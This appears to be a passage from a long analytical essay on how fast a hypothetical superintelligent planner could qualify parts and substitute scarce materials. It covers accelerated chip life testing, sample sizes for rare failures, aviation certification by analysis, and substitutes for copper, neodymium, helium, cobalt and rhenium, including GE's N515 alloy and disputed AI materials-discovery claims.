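Temperatures are in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. The activation energy, Eₐ, measures how strongly a reaction responds to heat. For a chip used at 55 °C (328 K) and tested at 125 °C (398 K), the difference in brackets is 0.000536. With Eₐ at 0.7 eV, Eₐ/k is about 8,120, the product is 4.35, and e^4.35 is about 78. A thousand test hours then represent 78,000 hours of use, or roughly nine years.

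A test that simulates nine years at 55 °C isn't always long enough. Monolithic Power Systems reproduces an example from AEC-Q100 in which a chip in a car runs for 12,000 hours at an average of 87 °C. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the chip ages only 8.6 times faster at 125 °C than in use, so a test at that temperature takes about 1,390 hours to cover the chip's life.

The formula makes it tempting to use an even hotter oven. At 0.7 eV, 300 hours at 150 °C do the work of 1,000 hours at 125 °C, and at 175 °C about 100 hours are enough. But the activation energy belongs to the failure and not to the chip, and one chip can fail in several ways. JEDEC points out that at 0.4 eV, the usual thousand hours represent only 1.4 years. Hotter tests make this error worse:

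| Test | Years of use at 55 °C if Eₐ is 0.7 eV | If Eₐ is 0.4 eV |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours at 125 °C | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| 300 hours at 150 °C | 8.9 | 0.8 |
| 103 hours at 175 °C | 8.9 | 0.5 |

An engineer who uses the wrong activation energy overstates a chip's proven life sixfold with the slow test and about seventeenfold with the fast one.

Extra heat can also change how a part fails. JEDEC warns that storing chips at very high temperatures can cause Kirkendall voiding, in which holes form where two joined metals diffuse into each other at different speeds. Above 180 °C, heat can suppress stress migration, a slow movement of metal atoms that damages a chip's wiring. A test that is too hot can therefore reject a good chip or pass a bad one. Heat tests also can't reveal failures that need cold, like that of the stiff O-rings on Challenger.

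Engineers have had more success speeding up humidity tests. JEDEC accepts 96 hours at 130 °C in place of 1,000 hours at 85 °C, both at 85 percent humidity. Knowing how chips corrode made this tenfold reduction possible, which is good evidence that thinking can replace waiting. But JEDEC advises against a related test in saturated steam, because condensation and pressure can cause damage that chips don't suffer in use. JEDEC's test for tin whiskers, the fine metal hairs that can grow from a tin coating and cause short circuits, only compares coatings and can't predict how fast whiskers will grow in a real product.

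Engineers often extrapolate from creep tests with the Larson-Miller formula, which assumes that, at a given stress, T·(C + log₁₀ t) is the same for every combination of absolute temperature T and time to rupture t in hours, with C around 20 for many alloys. By this formula, a 1,000-hour test at 1,061 °C represents 100,000 hours at 954 °C. If C is actually 15, the test represents only 37,000 hours. The formula also fails if the extra heat dissolves particles that strengthen the alloy, or if a protective oxide layer flakes off at only one of the two temperatures.

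### What 231 chips can't show

Even a perfectly accelerated test can miss rare failures if it covers too few chips. If a fraction p of all chips would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen chips all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 90 percent confidence, engineers need to bring that chance down to 10 percent, which takes about 2.3/p chips when p is small.

Showing that no more than 5 percent of parts fail takes 45 parts with no failures, the number NASA (2023) gives for one military standard. With no failures among 231 parts, the limit is about 1 percent, and with 2,300 it is 0.1 percent. Showing that no more than one chip in a million fails takes about 2.3 million chips, again with no failures.

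Carmakers want failure rates in the low parts per million. SAE International revised its guidance partly because the old version gave no method for demonstrating such rates. Low rates matter because the reliabilities of a car's parts multiply, as in Kremer's model. Even if each of Tesla's 1,600 silicon parts had only a one-in-a-million chance of failing, about one car in 600 would have a fault.

ZVEI says the 231-chip test isn't meant to prove such rates. The test catches design or material faults that affect many chips, while controls and inspections on the production line keep rare defects down. A new supplier therefore needs a well-run factory as well as a passed test, and customers can only judge the factory over time.

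Large samples come from products in use. If Tesla had put one new chip in every car it made, it would have needed almost three years at its mid-2021 pace to get 2.3 million into use. In an industrial explosion, a factory making a million robots a month would pass that number in ten weeks, but faults that take years to develop would not appear any sooner.

### What a good theory is worth

ZVEI recommends learning more from fewer chips through robustness validation. Engineers test chips until they fail, then measure how far beyond the car's required life the failures occur. A plain pass shows only that a chip survived the test, not how close it came to failing.

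Testing 30 chips until they wear out can't reliably show that only one in millions will fail early. Suppose their median lifetime is equivalent to 40 years of use, and the natural logarithms of their lifetimes follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 0.2, about one chip in two million would wear out within 15 years, but with 0.25, about one in 23,000 would. Thirty chips are too few to reliably tell 0.2 from 0.25, and they provide even less evidence about whether the far end of the curve has that shape.

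A planner with a good theory of wear could supply the missing shape. How many tests this saves depends on how much engineers can trust the theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner calculates a negligible failure rate and has a 95 percent chance of being right, and that if it is wrong, it has overlooked a fault that ruins one chip in a hundred. After about 620 chips pass without a failure, the possibility of that fault adds less than one failure per million to the expected failure rate. If the fault would ruin only one chip in ten thousand, reaching the same point takes about 16,500 chips. Both numbers are far smaller than 2.3 million.

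The natural source for the 95 percent is a record of earlier predictions about similar parts that engineers later checked. That record is long for a familiar chip in a familiar package but short for a new material. ZVEI wants engineers to verify the parameters of their wear models again for each new material. It notes that completely new failure modes are very rare, but that a failure mode that never mattered before can become a major issue.

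New materials can also make existing tests unusable. Engineers check whether a package is airtight by looking for leaking helium. This works for metal seals, but ZVEI warns that it is useless for polymer seals because polymers absorb gas. Someone who replaced a scarce metal seal with a polymer one would have to develop a new leak test before testing the seal.

### Months on the factory line

Chip factories show how much time better analysis can save in trial and error. An advanced chip goes through thousands of production steps, and turning a bare silicon wafer into finished circuits can take months. When a factory introduces a new process, many of the first chips don't work. Engineers examine the defects, adjust the machines and run more wafers. For leading-edge processes, this work has typically taken one to two years.

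If each round of requalification takes three months on the line and one month of analysis, six rounds take two years. A planner that analysed every wafer instantly would still need 18 months. It would save more time by learning enough from each round to need only three, which would cut the total to nine months. To do this, it could try many settings at once on different wafers and start new batches before earlier ones had finished, but it couldn't learn from a wafer that was still on the line.

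Simulation could replace some rounds, but this is difficult because the steps affect each other, so a small change early on may cause a defect hundreds of steps later. Sensors may also miss the cause, leaving the planner with no data to analyse. Other defects are so rare that they appear only when the factory runs thousands of wafers, just as a test of 231 chips is too small to reveal a one-in-a-million fault.

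The three months can be shortened too. Wafers spend part of that time queueing for busy machines, and a factory can send test wafers to the front if it accepts delays to the rest. Engineers can also run only the few steps they have changed. With enough spare machines, a planner could probably cut a round to weeks.

### Calculating instead of testing

Optimists can point to aviation, where manufacturers already replace some flight tests with calculation, a practice called certification by analysis. *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, 2025) reports that manufacturers have certified large antenna installations this way since the early 2000s. The antenna sits under a radome, a smooth cover on top of the fuselage. Regulators accept airflow simulations as evidence that the radome won't cause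 dangerous vibration on an aircraft they have already approved.

A small bump on a well-understood aircraft is a favourable case. But Bekemeyer and colleagues, who work for Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German Aerospace Center, say aircraft certification fundamentally relies on physical testing, even for minor modifications.

Predicting how much lift a wing can produce before it stalls is much harder. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) summarises a NASA workshop held that May on predicting this to within 5 percent. Stall speed varies with the inverse square root of maximum lift, so a 5 percent error moves a stall speed of 120 knots by about 3 knots. The participants saw substantial progress but agreed that the simulations couldn't yet serve as a basis for certification. Nobody had shown that the leading method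 could predict the lift of a realistic aircraft shape that its developers hadn't already used to check their models.

Not knowing the size of a prediction's error may be a bigger obstacle than the error itself. If designers knew that a prediction could be 5 percent off, they could build in a 5 percent margin. But Alonso, a co-author of NASA's guide to certification by analysis, told Aerospace America that the margin of error is unknown for many of the conditions an aircraft has to pass.

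A superintelligent planner might well write better airflow models, but it would still need measurements to check them against. Coleman and colleagues note that machine learning usually needs data from many aircraft configurations, while the existing simulations of their test aircraft cover only a few. A manufacturer that relies on calculation risks the model being wrong in conditions nobody has checked, which would give every aircraft of that design the same flaw.

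As Bekemeyer and colleagues point out, the nuclear industry also commonly certifies by analysis because its tests are costly and dangerous. Yet it spent 12 years qualifying Alloy 617, because engineers had to measure the metal's creep strength before they could calculate the stresses in a reactor vessel made from it.

### More samples, and building before the results

Testing more parts at once is the simplest way to save time, and it works well for failures that occur at random. To measure how often radiation flips a bit in a chip's memory, JEDEC asks for a million device-hours or ten failures. A laboratory can run 1,000 chips for 1,000 hours or 10,000 chips for 100 hours. It can also run the test on a mountain, where stronger cosmic radiation flips bits more often.

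Wear is harder to test by running many chips for a short time, because 10,000 chips that have each run for 100 hours are all still nearly new. Anyone who shortens a test this way risks the parts wearing out later, all at about the same time.

A planner could also start production while the test is still running. In an economy that doubles every year, waiting six weeks for every new part would leave output about 8 percent lower at any later date. If the planner builds at once, it loses six weeks of production whenever a new part fails its test. That production would have added about 8 percent to the stock of robots, so if one part in 20 fails, the expected loss is 0.4 percent. On these numbers, waiting for a chip test would rarely make sense, at least for robots that can't hurt anyone when they break down.

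Faults that take a long time to appear would be much more dangerous. When an economy doubles every year, three quarters of its robots are less than two years old. If every factory has used the same seal for two years, and the seal then starts to crack at two years old, three quarters of all robots contain it. When growth is this fast, even a very common part has been in use for only a short time.

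But fast growth also reduces how long a chip has to last. Binder expects such an economy to prefer cheap machines that wear out sooner. By the same Arrhenius calculation, a chip that has to last only two years at 55 °C needs about 225 hours of testing at 125 °C, or nine days instead of six weeks.

### Staying inside limits that have already passed

Much requalification already relies on tests of other parts. JEDEC lets a manufacturer qualify a family of chips that share a production process and design rules and have similar circuits. A new chip in a qualified family may need samples from one production lot instead of three. The manufacturer can also reuse some family data, but every new chip must pass its own tests for static electricity, electrical performance and, for most technologies, latch-up (a kind of internal short circuit).

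This may be the optimists' most useful reply for a planner, because the planner could choose the families in advance. It could test the extremes of a range of sizes, voltages and materials before any shortage, then pick designs from inside the range when a part ran out. Tesla's engineers had a related advantage in 2021, because they switched to chips already on the market and had only the controllers left to validate.

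The manufacturer accepts the risk that a new member of the family differs in some way that matters. JEDEC specifically warns about interactions between a chip and its package, since each may have passed its tests in a different pairing. The method helps least in a severe shortage, because every material in the tested range may have run out.

### Leaving tests out

The remaining option is a waiver, in which a customer or regulator allows a part to be used with less evidence than the rules normally require. Britain's ventilator programme relied on such waivers.

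Ordinary industry allows milder exceptions. For a unique and expensive component, JEDEC lets a maker test a third of the usual sample, 77 parts instead of 231. If all 77 pass, the result rules out a failure rate above 3 percent, compared with 1 percent for the full sample. After a failed test, JEDEC also lets a maker qualify the part before correcting the cause, if it can show that it has contained the problem.

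A waiver can eliminate all the waiting, but the part is still as likely to fail as before, and the user bears the consequences. This may be reasonable for a gearbox in a warehouse robot, because the factory can replace a broken gearbox and learn something from the failure. It would be reckless for a reactor vessel, because if the creep data were wrong, the vessel might run normally for years while the planner built dozens more from the same alloy.

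## Where the properties of materials limit substitution

A replacement metal that conducts too little electricity or softens at working temperature will make a poor machine, even if regulators waive tests or approve it quickly.

Research cannot change some properties of materials, such as the boiling point of helium (4.2 kelvin, about −269 °C), the melting point of nickel (1,455 °C), or the resistivity of pure copper at room temperature. But many of the limits engineers run into are less fixed. An alloy's strength depends on which elements go into it, in what amounts, and how its crystals form as it cools. Metallurgists have tried only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so better turbine alloys than today's may exist. In other cases a good material exists, but the best known process for making it is slow or needs scarce machines. A superintelligent planner could look for better alloys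 and better processes.

Even a fixed property matters only to products that depend on it. Fluorescent lamps use terbium, a rare earth element. In *Testimony before the Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight*, Duclos (2010), a chief scientist at General Electric (GE), which made both fluorescent lamps and light-emitting diodes, told Congress that the diodes need roughly a hundredth as much rare earth material for the same light, and no terbium. The diodes produce light in a different way, so nobody had to find another element that glows like terbium. In terms of the theorem about rigid designs, a fixed property caps output per unit of the scarce input only for designs that use that input.

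### Thicker wire

Aluminium conducts electricity about 61 percent as well as copper. An aluminium cable therefore needs 1.64 times the cross-section (1/0.61) to carry the same current with the same losses, which makes it 28 percent thicker. But aluminium has only 30 percent of copper's density, so the thicker cable weighs about half as much as the copper one (1.64 × 0.30).

This trade works well for overhead power lines, and power companies made it long ago. It works less well in a motor, where the windings have to fit into slots in an iron core. If a manufacturer fills the same slots with aluminium, the resistance rises by 64 percent. The heat in the windings grows with the square of the current, so to stay as cool as before, the motor can carry only √0.61, or 78 percent, of its former current. It therefore loses about 22 percent of its continuous torque, unless the manufacturer builds a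 larger motor with larger slots.

Aluminium also makes worse connections. Its surface forms an insulating oxide, and the metal slowly deforms under the pressure of a screw, so joints can loosen and overheat. Aluminium wiring caused fires in American houses built in the 1960s and 1970s. Better alloys and connectors have largely solved this problem, but aluminium's conductivity will always be 61 percent of copper's.

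A severe copper shortage would therefore do more harm than the simple comparison suggests, because the users who could switch most cheaply have already switched, and many of the remaining buyers use copper because they are short of space.

### Motors with weaker magnets

Strong permanent magnets contain neodymium, another rare earth. The cheap alternative is ferrite, a ceramic made mostly of iron oxide. Engineers compare magnets by energy product, which measures how much magnetic energy a given volume of magnet can maintain in an air gap, such as the one between the fixed and rotating parts of a motor. The energy product is about 400 kilojoules per cubic metre for a good neodymium magnet and about 35 for a good ferrite one.

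If no magnetic field leaks away, the smallest volume of magnet that can do the job is

V_magnet = B²·V_gap / (μ₀·(BH)max)

where B is the field in the gap, V_gap the gap's volume, μ₀ a physical constant and (BH)max the energy product. For a field of 0.5 tesla in a gap of 100 cubic centimetres, the formula gives:

| | Neodymium | Ferrite |
|---|---|---|
| Energy product (kJ/m³) | 400 | 35 |
| Magnet volume (cm³) | 50 | 570 |
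| Magnet weight (kg) | 0.4 | 2.8 |

A sensible designer would redesign the motor as well as swap the magnets. A motor's torque depends on the field in the gap, the current around the rotor, and the rotor's volume. If the designer accepts half the field and makes the motor twice as long, the torque stays the same. The magnets then have to supply a quarter of the energy per unit of gap volume, but the gap has twice the volume. They therefore supply half the energy in total, and 285 cubic centimetres of ferrite are enough. The drawbacks are the extra length and the additional iron and copper.

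Some motors have no permanent magnets. In an induction motor, the fixed coils induce currents in metal bars in the rotor, and those currents create the rotor's magnetic field. Tesla's first Model S used one. BMW and Renault have sold electric cars with motors whose rotors carry copper coils instead of magnets. In both types, the rotor currents produce heat, which reduces efficiency somewhat and makes cooling harder. Both types avoid a neodymium shortage but need more copper or aluminium.

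Motors without neodymium magnets work better in cars than in robots. A car has one or two large motors, and a few extra kilograms hardly matter. A humanoid robot has dozens of small motors, which benefit more from permanent magnets because they have little room for coils. Extra weight also adds up, because the elbow and shoulder have to lift the wrist motor. A superintelligence could put larger motors in the torso and pull the joints with cables, or use hydraulics, as Boston Dynamics did in earlier versions of its Atlas robot. Such a robot would probably be bulkier and need more maintenance, but it could do without neodymium.

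Neodymium magnets were developed in response to a cobalt shortage. According to InTeGrate's *Unit 2 Reading*, manufacturers used samarium-cobalt magnets in speakers, telephones and motors until the price of cobalt soared in the late 1970s. Researchers at General Motors and elsewhere then developed strong magnets that needed no cobalt. Samarium-cobalt had been the best magnet material found so far, but it was not the limit of what magnets could do. The new magnets, however, made manufacturers dependent on neodymium, whose supply is now a concern too.

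### Helium at very low temperatures

Helium is harder to replace because its low boiling point is a property of the element itself. The magnet in a hospital MRI scanner is usually a coil of niobium-titanium wire, which loses all electrical resistance below about 9 kelvin. Manufacturers have traditionally kept the coil cold in more than a thousand litres of liquid helium. No other liquid can do this, because helium is the only element that stays liquid at 4 kelvin under ordinary pressure. Hydrogen freezes at 14 kelvin and neon at about 25.

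Even so, a scanner's magnet can be kept cold without a bath of liquid helium. Philips sells scanners with about seven litres of helium sealed inside and kept cold by a refrigerator. This reduces the helium per scanner by more than 99 percent, though the refrigerator also uses some helium as its working gas. Other superconductors work at higher temperatures, including magnesium diboride, which works below 39 kelvin. A coil made from one of these could run at 20 kelvin, cooled by liquid hydrogen. The main obstacle then is the manufacturing process, which has to produce long, reliable wire at a reasonable cost.

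Engineers have fewer alternatives for cooling below about 1 kelvin. Many quantum computers sit in refrigerators that cool by mixing ordinary helium with helium-3, a rare isotope. No other pair of liquids cools this way. Magnetic refrigerators can reach similar temperatures without helium-3, but they usually remove much less heat and can't run continuously without extra stages.

The same isotope was easy to replace in another use. A shortage of helium-3 led to a congressional hearing, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Caught by Surprise* (2010). One major use was in detectors for smuggled nuclear material at ports, where the gas absorbs neutrons. Boron-10 absorbs slow neutrons about 70 percent as readily, and Duclos reported that GE had sped up work on boron detectors that needed no helium-3. Government laboratories were still evaluating these detectors. Whether helium-3 has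 a substitute therefore depends on the use.

### Substitutes for 62 metals

In *On the materials basis of modern society*, Graedel, Harper and colleagues (2013) looked for substitutes for nearly every metal. They listed the main uses of 62 metals and metalloids in 2008, covering at least 80 percent of each one's consumption by weight, which typically meant three to five uses. For each use, they searched the literature and interviewed materials scientists and product designers to find the best available substitute, even if it performed poorly.

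They then rated how well the substitute performed. An exemplary substitute scores 12.5, a good one 37.5, an adequate one 62.5 and a poor one 87.5. A metal's overall score depends on these ratings and on how much of the metal goes into each use, and a low score means the metal is easy to replace.

They give tungsten as an example. Half of all tungsten goes into cemented carbides, the very hard materials in drill bits and cutting tools, for which boron nitride is an adequate substitute. Another 32 percent goes into lamp filaments, electrodes, tool steels and turbine parts, for which molybdenum or its alloys with nickel are good substitutes. The remaining uses are too varied to have one substitute. If we leave those out, the weighted average is (0.50 × 62.5 + 0.32 × 37.5)/0.82, or about 53.

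Graedel and colleagues found that none of the 62 metals they studied had an exemplary substitute in all its major uses. For a dozen, substitutes for the major uses were inadequate or didn't seem to exist. Aluminium and zinc had fairly good substitutes, but copper, chromium, manganese and lead had no good ones for their major uses, and rhenium, rhodium, yttrium and several rare earths were also hard to replace. The researchers conclude that substitution no longer depends much on price, because often no substitute at any price would avoid making the product seriously worse.

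The finding that none of the 62 metals passed is weaker evidence of a limit than it sounds. If every metal had four major uses and 30 percent of all substitutes were exemplary, scattered at random, a metal would have less than a 1 percent chance of having exemplary substitutes for all four uses, and more often than not none of the 62 would pass. A planner also doesn't need to replace a metal everywhere. If tungsten ran short by a third, users with good substitutes could nearly cover the gap by switching, and drill-bit makers could keep using tungsten. The dozen metals with inadequate substitutes are much stronger evidence.

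Even where the ratings are favourable, the substitute may also be scarce. For rare earths and platinum-group metals, the best substitute is usually another member of the same group, with the same supply risk. *Solutions of Critical Raw Materials Issues Regarding Iron-Based Alloys* finds that nothing can fully replace chromium in stainless steel. Aluminium and silicon can reduce the amount of chromium, but silicon is itself a critical raw material, meaning that it is important and its supply is risky. Niobium or titanium could replace the tungsten and vanadium in tool steel, but both are also critical. *Alloy information helps prioritize material criticality lists* looks at several families of modern alloys and finds none that avoids critical metals.

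Chromium protects steel from corrosion at the surface, so manufacturers can use less of it by coating a cheaper, low-chromium steel instead of adding chromium throughout.

A rating of substitutes for an element leaves out most redesigns that replace a whole compound. *A self-reliance framework for identifying strategic advanced materials* distinguishes these from redesigns that replace one element within a compound. For example, platinum diselenide could replace indium oxide in a transistor with roughly the same electron mobility, provided it suits the rest of the device and the factory's manufacturing process. The framework does not yet have a method for combining such conditions into a single score.

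Graedel and colleagues rated rhenium's substitutes as very poor, yet they also report that GE had developed turbine alloys with little or no rhenium. Both can be true because the rating covers materials that could replace rhenium, while GE's engineers asked how little of it a turbine blade needed. In Scientific American's *Elemental Urgency*, Graedel says shortages should inspire engineers to design completely new materials. He and his colleagues expect such changes to be slow, though.

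### Saving cobalt after 1978

In 1978, insurgents invaded the mining region of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which produced most of the world's cobalt. Cobalt's average monthly price rose from $18 to $99 a kilogram in seven months, according to Mining Engineering's *Global trends affecting the supply security of cobalt* (2017). In *Cobalt*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Barbera (1982) estimated how American users responded.

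Barbera assumed that without the price rise, each industry would have used as much cobalt per unit of output as in 1971–1975, and compared this with what it actually used from 1976 to 1980. He also estimated how many percent consumption falls when the price rises by 1 percent, both within a year and in the long run:

| Use | Estimated saving, 1976–1980 | Response within a year | Long-run response |
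|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engines and gas turbines | 10% | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Magnets and electrical parts | 22% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Tools and machinery | 24% | not given | 0.27 |
| Paints | 15% | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Chemical catalysts | 6% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Ceramics and glass | 38% | not given | 0.37 |
| All uses | 19% | not given | 0.32 |

The savings are averages over a period that began before the price rise, so they probably understate how far consumption had fallen by the end. But they also include changes that might have happened anyway, such as the move to water-based paints, which need no cobalt.

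How quickly an industry switched away from cobalt depended largely on whether it already had a replacement. Loudspeaker makers had begun using ceramic magnets in the late 1950s, after an earlier rise in cobalt prices, and by 1980 nearly all car radios had them. Toolmakers found that cemented carbides could be made with less cobalt, and cut it from about 10 percent of the material to 7 percent by 1981.

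Engine makers took longer. They quickly cut waste and recycled more scrap, but even existing alloys with little or no cobalt needed so much testing that they weren't fully introduced until 1981. Newly developed alloys were just reaching the market in 1982. Meanwhile, engine makers paid more for cobalt. A military engine cost $3 million to $4 million and contained about 900 pounds of cobalt, so even at $100 a pound the metal would have been at most about 3 percent of the price.

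When an input is a small share of costs and output doesn't change, the response of its use to its price is roughly the elasticity of substitution (σ). In the first worked example, where an input worth 1 percent of costs fell to a tenth of its normal supply, the engine estimates of 0.03 and 0.17 leave output at 12 percent and 26 percent of normal. Engine makers would therefore still have lost most of their output after six years of adjustment. The overall estimate of 0.32 leaves output at 67 percent. Neither engine estimate was statistically significant. The war stopped mining only briefly, so cobalt users never faced a shortage anywhere near as severe as the one in the example. Their experience shows that industry can cut its use of a specialised metal by a fifth within a few years, but it is much weaker evidence of how industry would cope with losing nine tenths.

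Some of the savings also lowered quality. Mining Engineering reports that manufacturers later put cobalt back into certain products to improve performance.

### Half the rhenium

GE's turbine blades were a harder test of substitution than car radios. Rhenium greatly strengthens nickel alloys at high temperature, and GE's standard blade alloy, René N5, contained 3 percent of it. In *Materials for a Non-Steady-State World* (2016), Schafrik, who ran GE Aviation's materials department, reports that the price of rhenium had reached five times its old level by 2008. GE calculated that its own needs would exceed the world's supply within a few years. A higher price couldn't bring much more rhenium to market, because producers get it only as a by-product of refining copper and molybdenum.

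GE began recycling every alloy that contained rhenium and used other alloys where a part didn't need the strength. It also set out to halve the rhenium in its blades without changing their shape or performance. *Rhenium reduction (2010)* announced the resulting alloy, René N515, which contains 1.5 percent rhenium.

The engineers started with software that predicted an alloy's properties from its composition, based on 25 years of GE's tests. They spent three months comparing its predictions with cast samples, which matched reasonably well. After three more months of modelling, they skipped the usual intermediate batches and ordered full-scale ones. They then cast real blades, machined and coated them, tested many specimens, and ran engines. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the alloy two years after the work began, instead of the usual four to six.

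Schafrik attributes the time saved to doing tasks in parallel, not to doing each one faster. He adds that even perfect software wouldn't guarantee that a new material reached products sooner. The N515 timetable supports him. A planner that knew the right composition on the first day could have saved at most the first six months, unless it could also have persuaded the regulator to accept fewer tests.

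Lipmann (2010), a rhenium trader, doubted that the new alloy would suit the hottest engines, noting that GE had claimed similar oxidation resistance at 1,175 °C while designers were aiming for 1,650 °C at the turbine inlet. But 1,650 °C is the temperature of the gas. Nickel would melt at that temperature, so engine makers cool and coat the blades. By 2016, Schafrik reported that GE used N515 in all its high-performance engines and that rhenium cost less than $3,000 a kilogram, down from a 2008 peak that Lipmann had put at $12,000. Both men had an interest in the matter, but the alloy's use in those engines is better evidence than Lipmann's forecast.

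Lipmann was right that engine makers always want to run hotter, and will use rhenium to do so if they can get it. But a planner that mainly wanted more turbines could accept ones that run slightly cooler and less efficiently.

GE also worked on a process bottleneck. Its strongest turbine disks came from metal powder, which suppliers had to shape very slowly in special heated presses. GE expected a shortage of these presses within five to ten years. Engineers had tried and failed three times over two decades to make a similar alloy by ordinary casting and forging. They then used better models to find a narrow range of compositions that might work. The new alloy, René 65, took four years to qualify instead of the usual 10 to 12, and could replace the powder alloy in disks that didn't need the powder alloy's full temperature range. Qualifying it involved 250 forgings, ten forging suppliers and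 a million hours of testing, enough to keep about 29 test machines running continuously for four years.

All of this was fast by the standards of the industry. Schafrik gives the usual times to introduce a material:

| Change | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Modified material, non-critical part | 2–5 years |
| Modified material, critical part | 4–6 years |
| New material, critical part | 10–12 years |
| New class of material or process | up to 20 years or more |

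He thinks the first three can be halved at fairly low risk. The last is harder. In the 1980s, GE began studying titanium aluminides, which weigh half as much as nickel alloys but are brittle. The aluminides entered airline service in 2011, after suppliers increased production from a few thousand kilograms a year to 450,000.

N515 would not have been enough in an industrial explosion. If demand for turbine blades doubled every year and the supply of rhenium stayed the same, a two-year programme that halved the rhenium in each blade would allow one more year of growth. Recycling would add little, because at that growth rate the blades made five years ago equal only a thirty-second of this year's production. GE also worked on alloys with no rhenium, which would remove the rhenium limit for any engine that could use them.

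The supply of copper's by-products, such as rhenium, would grow if copper mining grew along with everything else, as in Binder's model. But if the planner replaced copper with aluminium, refiners would have less rhenium and cobalt to recover, which could undo other substitutions that depend on those metals. Copper mines produced 43 percent of the world's cobalt in 2015, according to Mining Engineering.

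### Materials found by AI

Optimists hope that AI will find materials much better than the best ones known today. The number of candidates has grown. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, including about 380,000 that it judged stable. Laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, about one for every 500 on the stable list. The number is low mostly because laboratories had tried to make so few.

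A crystal counts as stable in such a calculation if its atoms have less energy in that arrangement than in any competing mixture of known compounds. The calculation usually assumes a perfect crystal at absolute zero. In a hot furnace, atoms of similar size often swap places, and the result may be a disordered version of a known compound. A stable compound also isn't necessarily useful. To replace neodymium, a compound has to make a strong magnet, keep its magnetism in a hot motor, and be cheap to produce. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined GNoME's predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

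The A-Lab project at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried to close the gap between predicting materials and making them. Its robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the products with X-rays, while software interpreted the measurements and planned the next attempt. In 2023, its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 new target compounds in 17 days. A group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the software's analysis of the X-ray patterns was often wrong, and that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered forms of known compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, replied that the purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and conceded that a human could analyse the samples better.

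The critics make a good case that the A-Lab's count of new materials was wrong, which is a reason to distrust announced totals. But the dispute doesn't show that automated laboratories can't work. The robots did mix, heat and measure samples without people, and a superintelligent planner should excel at tasks like reading X-ray patterns.

Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, instead starts from a desired property and generates crystals to suit it. The team asked for a material with a bulk modulus, a measure of stiffness, of 200 gigapascals and had one candidate made. Its measured value was 169, so the prediction was still close enough to be useful for choosing what to test. A critic soon argued that this compound, too, was a disordered one that chemists had known since the 1970s. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans for an automated materials laboratory in Britain.

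There is less evidence on how much AI speeds up industrial research. A widely cited 2024 paper claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44 percent more materials with AI's help. In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the paper's data.

None of the materials in these announcements was in volume production at the time. N515 comes closest to being an AI-designed material in volume production, because its designers used a model fitted to thousands of earlier tests of similar alloys for the same kind of part. A planner looking for an entirely new kind of magnet would have far fewer relevant measurements and would need its automated laboratories to produce the rest.

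Automated laboratories also help mainly with the early stages. A robot that makes a few grams of powder a day doesn't show how to cast a blade or produce 450,000 kilograms a year. A planner in a hurry may therefore do better with materials that factories already make. *Sustainable metals*, which looks at how industry could stop emitting carbon within two or three decades, expects that most solutions that can be scaled up enough will substitute existing materials and use modified equipment, rather than rely on new materials or entirely new processes. Similarly, some of the alloys that helped engine makers during the cobalt shortage were older ones that researchers had rediscovered.
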